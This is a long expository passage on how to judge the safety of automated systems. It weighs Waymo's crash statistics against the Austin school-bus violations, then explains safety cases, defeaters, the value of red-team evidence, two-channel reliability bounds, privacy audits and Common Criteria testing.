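| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its staff judged which of Waymo's crashes a person would have reported to the police, and over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. The estimated reduction in injury crashes has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a paper by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles, close to today's 82%, although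 Waymo has refined the human benchmark since then.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so these figures don't show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, which affects crash rates. Newer cars with better safety equipment explain little of the gap. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its taxis had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people.

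The evidence from single cities is weaker. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22.

### Why deaths take more miles to measure

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. They used the American average at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the Poisson formula gives the chance of none in n miles as e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5% gives the rule of three again, now for miles:

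e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo was 3.5 million miles short of that total at the end of June 2026. It was already driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so it must have passed the total in July.

But the calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's probably includes some. The website Failure First counts two deaths in reported crashes involving Waymo vehicles, both complicated crashes with several vehicles. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 578 million miles. The national average would predict about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so two deaths are no evidence that Waymo is better or worse.

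The national average is also a poor benchmark for city taxis. It covers every type of road, and it spreads a death in a two-car crash over both cars' miles, whereas Waymo's record would count the whole death against Waymo's miles alone. Waymo has prepared local benchmarks for fatal crashes, but says it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a difference. For now it cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who caused them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

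### The Atlanta video and Austin's cameras

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and down its other side. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after seeing a media report. It knew of only that incident, but because Waymo was driving two million miles a week, it considered earlier ones very likely.

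Korosec (2025) reports in *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* that Waymo explained the Atlanta incident by saying the taxi could not see the lights or the stop sign from where it was.

The video led the school district in Austin, Texas, to look through its own recordings. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. An assistant chief of the district's police says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the bus drivers had reported a Waymo taxi, but the recordings contained many violations by the taxis. The district had unintentionally created a good red-team test, because the cameras covered every bus and did not depend on Waymo's own account of what its cars had seen.

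Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter the district's lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about one and a half a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of a taxi and was still in the road when the taxi drove past a stopped school bus. The district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the roads in the early morning and late afternoon on school days until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

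### The software fix and the recall

Waymo explained the fault in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour, it sometimes treated a taxi that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way and needing to move. Each behaviour makes sense separately, but the combination caused harm, much as two safe requests together made a humanoid robot hit an obstacle.

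Engineers found the fault in October and installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

The district's letter complained that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that the update was in place. The complaint about the assurance is fair, but the five violations don't show that the finished fix failed. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the last of the 19 happened by 14 November, when some taxis may still have had the old software.

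The first clear sign of trouble came on 1 December. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* quotes the district as saying that Waymo had received its 20th citation two weeks after finishing the update. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo said a few days later that it believed the new software handled school buses better than human drivers do.

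In early December, the district and Waymo also ran a four-hour joint test, which the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, describes in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district supplied a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. Waymo updated its software again about two weeks later, but the cameras recorded two or three more violations after the test.

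Such a test can show whether a car recognises different patterns of lights, but it was unlikely to measure the failure rate. Even 100 encounters without a failure would rule out only rates above about 3%, and a car park doesn't have the queues of impatient drivers found on real roads.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

A violation on 12 January 2026 shows what was missing from the car park. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

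An empty Waymo taxi approached an oncoming school bus on a wide Austin street and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus. The taxi sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who helps the cars with confusing situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, five were ordinary passenger cars.

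School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings in its headline. The board has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or of the others in Austin. But on these facts, the taxi had stopped and was waiting, and it moved because a remote assistant gave it false information. The fault described in the recall notice did not cause this, and correcting the priority-vehicle feature would not have prevented it. The remote assistants are part of the system whose safety is in question, but a test of the car alone leaves them out.

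By then, the district had counted 24 violations. Harris (2026) put the total at 25 in early April. So the cameras recorded 19 violations in the 13 weeks up to mid-November and only six in the 21 weeks after. School holidays explain part of the drop, but Waymo's mileage in Austin was growing fast at the time, so the software changes very probably helped.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The totals are confidential.

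This seems to conflict with Austin's figures, in which most violations came before that date. If NHTSA counted all 19 of the earlier violations, it must know of at least 20 later ones, but Austin's published tally includes only six. The rest would have to come from other cities, from Waymo's own reports, or from Austin after April. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions six violations recorded by schools in Atlanta, too few to make up the difference.

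The fix could have sharply reduced the rate of incidents per mile even though most of them happened after it. The first incident that Waymo traced to the fault was on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before it finished the update, and almost a year has passed since the update. The taxis also drive much more now. Waymo had covered 10.7 million miles in Austin by December 2025 and 21.1 million by the following June. But NHTSA's statement does establish that the taxis kept passing stopped buses after Waymo had reported the remedy complete.

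Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Several school months without a citation would be good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has a camera. The lack of citations is weaker evidence in cities where a citation depends on somebody filming the taxi, and part of the period was the summer holiday.

### How both records can be true

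The crash statistics average over every mile, and a taxi drives very few of its miles near a school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo could therefore have truthfully reported large reductions in crashes even if its cars had injured a child in every one of the 25 violations in Austin. Its injury crashes would have risen from 183 to 208, still 80% fewer than the 1,024 expected from human drivers. If all 25 injuries had been serious, its serious-injury crashes would have risen from 3 to 28, about half the number expected from human drivers.

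The violations added nothing to either count because no taxi hit anyone. A car that passes a stopped school bus one second after a child has crossed adds no more to the crash record than a car that waits. But the taxi that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 does count, since Education Week (2026) reports that the child had minor injuries.

Waymo's taxis have also had trouble in other rare situations. In a 2026 recall notice, NHTSA describes software that could let a taxi slow down and then drive into standing water on a fast road. Another notice describes taxis that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. In both cases, Waymo restricted where or when its taxis could drive while it worked on a remedy. Austin had asked for roughly the same thing during school hours.

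### What Waymo's defenders and Philip Koopman infer

Waymo answers questions about school buses partly by citing its overall safety record. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Axios that its taxis have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) asked whether the outrage at Waymo was disproportionate, given how badly people behave around school buses. Austin's cameras now record just over 7,000 illegal school bus passes a year, nearly all by human drivers.

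That last comparison proves little, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo taxis. A better argument considers total harm. A reader raised it in a comment to Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who studied how ice and slopes affect the provable following distance. The reader asked whether it isn't worth accepting that driverless cars are less safe in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths and injuries overall.

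Koopman accepts comparisons with human drivers but not offsetting one risk against another in this way. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, written in early 2026, he estimates that Waymo's record at school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, and counts two failed fixes. He argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and wants some similar penalty to force a company to stop driving in situations its cars keep getting wrong.

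The comparison with a licence holder depends on treating the whole fleet as one driver. Waymo's mileage in Austin in the first half of 2026 equals that of about 1,700 people who each drive 12,000 miles a year, and if the 25 violations were spread among them, none of them would lose a licence. But those people would not all share the same fault. Because one piece of software drives every Waymo car, a regulator has good reason to treat a repeated mistake as one driver's habit.

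His other argument bears directly on the statistics. If the violations began with new software, as Waymo's recall notice says they did with the August release, then the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave. The crash record still stands, since the reduction in injuries has stayed near 80% through years of updates, but 271 million miles provide no assurance that the next release will handle school buses as the last one did.

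It is uncertain how much worse Waymo is than human drivers at stopping for school buses. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* puts it at 65 times worse, because one in four Waymo taxis in Austin passed a bus illegally, compared with one in 263 other vehicles. This comparison is per vehicle, but it should be per encounter with a stopped school bus. A taxi that works all day can easily drive ten times as far as a private car, and adjusting for that alone would reduce the ratio to 6.5. The figure also assumes a fleet of just over 100 taxis, each of which would have had to drive about 570 miles a day to account for Waymo's mileage in early 2026. The fleet was therefore probably larger and the true ratio smaller. Koopman calls his own figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

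### What a bound for school buses would need

Settling the matter would require knowing how often Waymo's taxis meet a stopped bus they must wait for, how many times they fail to wait, and how often human drivers fail in the same situation. Only some of this is public. The district knows how many drivers pass its buses but hasn't published how many stop. According to Education Week, Waymo's safety chief has said that its taxis encounter school buses thousands of times a week, but didn't say how many of those encounters involved a bus with its stop arm out.

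With those figures, a useful bound would take weeks rather than years. Suppose each of Austin's 519 buses makes 160 drivers wait on each of 180 school days. That is about 15 million encounters a year, so 7,000 illegal passes would mean that about one driver in 2,100 fails to wait. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 6,400 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its taxis do no worse. One violation would raise that to about 10,000. The 160 is invented, but even if the true number were ten times higher, Waymo would need tens of thousands of encounters, which a fleet that has thousands a week could reach within a school year.

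The count would have to restart whenever Waymo changed the relevant software, and it would have to include the remote assistants' answers. Someone other than Waymo would have to identify the violations, because a taxi that fails to recognise a stopped bus may not record that it met one. Matching the taxis' location logs against the buses' locations and camera recordings would solve this in Austin, but in most other places the school district would first have to buy the cameras.

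## Combining a proof and a red-team record in a safety case

Waymo's crash rates and Austin's bus cameras are both good evidence, but they support different claims. In a safety case, a developer lists each claim with its evidence, so that nobody cites a low injury rate as evidence of safety around school buses. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965.

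### Breaking a large claim into small ones

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases with special attention to doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

They want each step up the tree to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too. This often requires an extra claim, called a sideclaim. For example, if an argument deals with hazards one at a time, the sideclaim is that the list of hazards is complete.

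Strictness also exposes loose wording. One of their examples is the claim that a program passed a certain number of tests. Almost any program will eventually pass that many if failures along the way are ignored. The claim has to be that the program passed them in a row, with no other failures.

A theorem of the form "if A, then P" fits this structure well, because each assumption in A can become a claim of its own. Take the proof that, under certain assumptions, 111 m is a safe following distance at 30 m/s. Suppose a developer's top claim is that its car will never run into the car in front on a dry motorway. The argument might look like this:

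| Claim | Evidence | What the red team tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If claims 2 to 6 are true, the car never hits the car in front | Machine-checked proof | A second proof checker |
| 2. The car can always brake at 4 m/s² or more | Track tests, maintenance records | Worn tyres, hot brakes, a full load, steep hills |
| 3. It responds within one second | Timing measurements | An overloaded computer, late sensor messages |
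| 4. It measures gaps and speeds correctly | Sensor tests | Low sun, spray, oddly shaped trailers |
| 5. The car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s² | Braking data for cars on the road | Sports cars, a front car that hits something |
| 6. The software follows the proved rule | Code review, proofs about the code | Fuzzing, unusual traffic |

The sideclaim that claims 2 to 6 cover everything the theorem assumes is false. The theorem also assumes that the car starts at a safe distance, and another driver can violate this assumption by cutting in 20 m ahead. This omission is a defeater that a reviewer could find.

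The table also helps the red team decide where to spend its time. Simulating cars that satisfy all the assumptions would mostly retest the theorem, so the team is more likely to find a crash by simulating cars that violate an assumption, such as cars with worn tyres.

A red team's clean record needs an argument connecting it to the safety case's top claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case for omitting this kind of argument and linking evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests.

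### Recording and answering defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, for example because the developer tested the brakes only with new tyres. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a car with worn tyres that decelerates at only 3 m/s².

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method in which anyone reviewing the case can attach a doubt to any part of the tree, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until somebody resolves the doubt, the claim it points to counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one. If an investigation shows the doubt to be mistaken, the case stands, and the developer can keep the exchange as a note for the next person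 who has the same worry. If the doubt is justified, the developer has to either change the case, and perhaps the system, or openly accept the flaw as a residual risk and justify in writing that it is small enough.

To account for the driver who cuts in, the developer could add a claim about how the car restores a safe gap, but it would also have to weaken the top claim, since no braking rule can prevent every crash after a sudden cut-in. Mobileye's researchers similarly promised only that their car would never cause a crash.

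People who build a case tend to look for evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest having a separate team build a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. This team needs only one strong defeater, just as an attacker needs only one vulnerability. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that a team in complete isolation might raise objections unrelated to the original argument. DARPA's testers read the designs and attended the meetings, so they did not have that problem.

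In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) drew on 46 papers to work out what a record of a defeater should contain. Their 16 items include how someone found it (by red-teaming, for instance), the finder's expertise, the system version, the affected part, the severity, the risk remaining after the fix, and the events that should reopen the question. Recording the version would have helped in Austin, where the district and Waymo disagreed over violations that happened while an update was still reaching the taxis. So far, Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two case studies.

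*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that scores such records by giving the number of resolved defeaters beside the total. The measure doesn't account for how serious each defeater is, so with 19 out of 20 resolved, the last one could be a spelling mistake or a brake failure. It also doesn't define how much confidence should rise with each defeater resolved.

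### When a counterexample appears

Suppose the red team finds that a car with worn tyres brakes at only 3 m/s². Claim 2 is then false. The theorem is still true, but the top claim has lost its support, however many other cars braked well. The developer should stop relying on the 111 m gap until it has dealt with the problem.

The developer could set the braking figure at 3 m/s² and keep a gap of 157 m, which would invite more drivers to cut in. It could require tyre checks, which adds a claim that garages carry them out, or keep the cars off the road in conditions where they brake badly. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention adding a monitor that detects the dangerous condition while the system is running, but then somebody has to show that the monitor works. Each option changes the case in more than one place, so the red team needs to attack the new version and not just repeat the test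 that failed. Waymo's software fix for school buses, for example, did not address wrong answers from remote assistants.

A crash in which claims 2 to 6 were all true would be worse, because the fault would lie in the proof, its checker or the list of assumptions, and every other product that relied on the same proof would also be in doubt. For this reason, organisations that used Lean for security-critical work were advised to recheck their proofs after the forged Collatz disproof.

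Some counterexamples are real but rare, such as a front car that stops dead because it hits a boulder. The developer may accept that one as a residual risk. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) warn that small risks add up. Ten minor unresolved warnings might be acceptable, but not a hundred. Other residual doubts come from surroundings the developer can't control. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests managing some of these doubts by monitoring the safety case while the system operates.

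### How much a failed attack should reassure anyone

Let g be the probability, in a reviewer's judgement, that the guarantee holds in use, meaning that the theorem is correct and its assumptions are true. Let d be the chance that the red team would find a flaw if one existed. If the guarantee holds, the attack is certain to fail. If it doesn't, the attack still fails with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's belief after a failed attack should be

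g / (g + (1 − g)(1 − d))

Suppose the reviewer is 90% confident that the system has no flaw, and the red team then finds none. If the team would find a real flaw 60% of the time, the reviewer's confidence rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 95.7%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, confidence rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 90.9%, an increase of less than one percentage point.

Assurance 2.0 evaluates evidence the same way, by comparing how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the stronger team and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 for the weaker one. The weaker team's result has little value as evidence because a flawed system would produce it almost as often as a sound one.

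The ratio also depends on how well the testers recognise a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) work through an example with invented probabilities in which a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33.1% of the time, a ratio of about 3. The weak point is the test oracle, the program that checks whether each output is right. They then require a specification that is easier to test against, which makes a good oracle more likely. An incorrect program then passes only 13.3% of the time, and the ratio rises to about 7.5 without any more tests.

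A developer could estimate d by planting flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the red team finds. If the team finds six out of ten, the best estimate of d is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 26% to 88%. Across that interval, belief after a failed attack would range from 92.4% to 98.7%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because someone has already thought of them.

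A second failed attack by an equally good team would raise belief from 95.7% to 98.3% if the team's chance of finding the flaw did not depend on what the first team had missed. This independence is unlikely because a flaw that one good team has missed is probably a hard one, so the second team's chance is below 60%. Choosing a second team with different methods helps.

### Why a proved rate of one in a billion isn't the real rate

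A reviewer who is 95.7% sure of a guarantee has a 4.3% doubt left. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what such a doubt does to a very small calculated risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A report that calculates a risk of one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

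Now suppose a developer has proved that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and that it would fail once in a thousand uses if the guarantee didn't hold. After the stronger team's failed attack, the risk per use is

0.957 × 0.000000001 + 0.043 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000043

or about one in 23,500. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. Improving the proved rate to one in a trillion would change nothing noticeable, whereas halving the doubt would halve the risk. Getting the second term down to one in a billion would require a doubt of one in a million. Starting from 90%, that would take 13 failed attacks by teams as good as the stronger one, all independent of each other.

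Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model fits the situation, and whether the calculations are right. A machine-checked proof greatly reduces calculation errors. It does much less to ensure that the model fits the situation, since the model may leave out worn tyres or drivers who cut in. If a reviewer is 95% sure of the model and 99.99% sure of the calculations, a better proof checker can remove almost none of the doubt.

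They also give evidence that flawed arguments are common. One statistical estimate is that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. These figures describe published science, not verified software, so they support the general warning better than any particular value of P(not A).

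One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but point out that when the estimated risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative estimate will be higher. They answer the objection that nobody can remove all doubt by noting that a second, independent argument still reduces it, because both arguments would have to be flawed for the conclusion to lose its support.

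### A tested system with a possibly perfect backup

Engineers can apply this answer by building a second safeguard. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was required only to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler.

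Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary systems doesn't give the chance that both fail, because some situations are hard for both, as the Knight and Leveson experiment showed. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed that a different pair of probabilities can be multiplied. They call the two systems channels. The first probability, p_A, is the chance that the tested channel, A, fails on a random demand. The second, p_B, is the chance that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

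The reactor is in danger only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, that can't happen. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because whether B is perfect is fixed by its design and doesn't vary between demands. For known values of p_A and p_B, learning that B has a flaw somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a given demand. With two ordinary channels, A's failure suggests that the demand is hard, which makes B more likely to fail too.

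In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B, and a reviewer's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the reviewer should wonder whether B's developers misunderstood them as well. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a separate term, C, for the chance of a fault common to both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They consider 1 in 100,000 a plausible and cautious value for C. With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the bound is 2 in 100,000. Lowering both probabilities to 1 in 10,000 would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the bound slightly above 1 in 100,000.

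An Airbus A340 had such a common fault in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Both fuel-control computers had faults, and the one the aircraft selected as healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system used its output only if both computers had failed completely. Littlewood and Rushby trace the problem to a mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer. Proving that each component met its requirements would not have helped, because the mistake was in the requirements. This is also why they define perfection as never failing dangerously rather than as having a valid proof.

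The bound holds only for random demands, and attackers choose their inputs deliberately. If an attacker finds an input that always defeats A, p_A is 1 for that attack. The bound is then no better than p_B, which is 1 in 100 in the example, so the backup has to be good enough by itself.

A backup can also act when it shouldn't. An unnecessary reactor shutdown mainly costs money, but a humanoid robot that stops abruptly may fall on somebody. Littlewood and Rushby treat these false alarms as a separate risk to weigh against the protection the backup provides.

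### Where the probabilities come from

Random testing can establish a p_A as low as about 1 in 10,000, which by the rule of three takes 30,000 demands in a row without a failure. No comparable test exists for p_B, so experts have to judge it from the simplicity of the design, the proofs and what the proofs leave out. Littlewood and Rushby suggest values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but they admit nobody has experience making such estimates. A single failure in the final tests ends the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say the whole channel must then be replaced.

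British assessors often refuse to accept any figure below a fixed limit, around 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, however strong the argument. This crudely allows for doubt about the argument itself. Littlewood and Povyakalo offer a less arbitrary method in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, which Littlewood and Rushby sum up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". A reviewer who is 95% sure that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for p_B, can be at least 85% sure that the product is below 1 in 100 million. The remaining doubt, up to 15%, matters far more than the tiny rate.

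The strongest criticism of such calculations comes from Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and found that all of them could give implausible answers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recount one example, in which a system is considered safe if its developers have dealt with every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the confidence in the system's safety calculated by one method fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Methods that average confidence in the smaller claims have a similar weakness, since the average of 19 claims at 95% and one at 5% is still 90.5%.

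Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should reject an argument containing such a weak claim before calculating anything. That is reasonable, but then the reviewers catch the error by judgement and the calculation adds little.

Their new method also produces an odd result. If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, and the two are independent, the combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their confidence that the two kinds of evidence are diverse enough, say 90%, and get about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in it is low. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so a developer could improve its score by discarding the code analysis. Combining a proof and a red-team record this way could cause the same problem.

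The formula used to combine confidence estimates can matter more than the estimates themselves. In one argument about taking a dangerous AI function offline within a week, reviewers put their confidence in the three necessary steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives 22%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which total more than 100% here and so leave no confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that multiplication is correct in this case because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps worked.

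*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats probability as one of four perspectives, alongside logical soundness, the search for defeaters and residual risks, and doesn't use it to decide whether a system is safe. Probabilities are more useful for comparing options, such as whether a better oracle would reduce doubt more than another month of attacks. Refusing to use numbers is also dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers trusted calculated risks over their engineers' concerns about the seals.

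### Measuring privacy from both sides

Differential privacy avoids some of these difficulties, because a proof and an attack can put limits on the same number. The guarantee concerns programs that learn from personal records, and it limits how much the result can reveal about whether any one person's record was included. A program is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

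P(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without it)

Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, and at ε = 1 it can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

To audit the guarantee, a tester trains many models with a chosen record and many without it, then has an attack program guess which are which. Let α be the share of models trained without the record that the attack wrongly says contain it, and β the share trained with the record that it misses. If S is the set of models for which the attack answers "included", the definition says that 1 − β ≤ e^ε × α, so

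ε ≥ ln((1 − β) / α)

An attack with a 1% false-positive rate and a 50% miss rate therefore implies an ε of at least ln(0.5 / 0.01), or about 3.9, before allowing for sampling error. If the rates come from 1,000 models of each kind, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.8% and the true hit rate as low as 46.9%, which lowers the bound to about 3.2 at 95% confidence.

If the developer has proved that ε is at most 8, the two results agree, and the true value lies between 3.2 and 8. If the developer claims to have proved that ε is at most 2, the proof, the program or an assumption is almost certainly wrong. No one has to estimate how skilled the attackers were, because a weak attack gives a lower bound further below the true value.

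Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used an audit to refute a published guarantee. The developers of a new training method had claimed an ε of 0.21, with a tiny allowance for exceptions. At that level, an attack that tries to flag models trained on a particular record should flag them at most about 1.23 times as often as models trained without it. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models with a chosen record and 100,000 without it. Their attack flagged 4.9% of the models trained with the record and 0.17% of the others, a ratio of about 28. After allowing for sampling error, they concluded with 99.99999999% confidence that ε was above 2.79.

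An audit can also expose a false assumption. The standard proofs for private training assume that the program picks each batch of records at random. Many developers shuffle the records and work through them in order, which is faster, but calculate ε as if the batches were random. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues audited this practice in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) and found that it overstated privacy by a factor of up to four.

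A low audit result is harder to interpret. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, designed test records that language models memorise more readily. On a small model trained without privacy protection, their attack detected 49.6% of the records at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 4.2% for the earlier approach. By the formula, the new attack implies an ε of at least 3.9 and the old one at least 1.4, although the model has no privacy guarantee. When they audited a model with a proved ε of 4, they obtained a lower bound of about 1. The model may be more private than its proof guarantees, or a better attack may raise the lower bound to 4.

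## What regulators and outside reviewers require

Developers usually write their own safety cases, so someone else has to decide what evidence a case must contain and whether that evidence is good enough. Official standards for security products and aircraft software specify how to combine proofs and tests. The newer rules for driverless cars and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) leave much more of this to the developer.

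### Proofs and penetration tests in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. An independent laboratory checks the product at one of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level requires more evidence that the product's security features work, but not necessarily more features.

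The Common Criteria require formal methods only at the two highest assurance levels, EAL6 and EAL7. At EAL6, the developer must supply a formal model of the security policy. At EAL7, the developer must also write the functional specification and high-level design in formal notation and prove that they correspond. The developer has to show how the code implements this design, but doesn't have to prove it. The seL4 proofs cover the C code, so they go further than EAL7 requires.

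Penetration testing is compulsory at every level, even for a product with a proof. At EAL6 and EAL7, the product has to withstand attackers with "high" attack potential. Version 3.1 of the evaluation manual measures attack potential in points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. For example, if an expert (6 points) with sensitive design information (7) and specialised equipment (4) needs two months (7) to break a product that anyone can buy (0), the attack scores 24. That is within the "high" range, so the product fails. If the same attack takes three months (10), it scores 27, and the product can pass with a known residual vulnerability.

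A product can therefore keep its certificate after a successful attack, if the attack is difficult enough. But the attack can become easier without any change to the product. If somebody publishes the design information, the attack's score drops from 27 to 20, and the product would no longer pass. AI tools that shorten the search for flaws have a similar effect.

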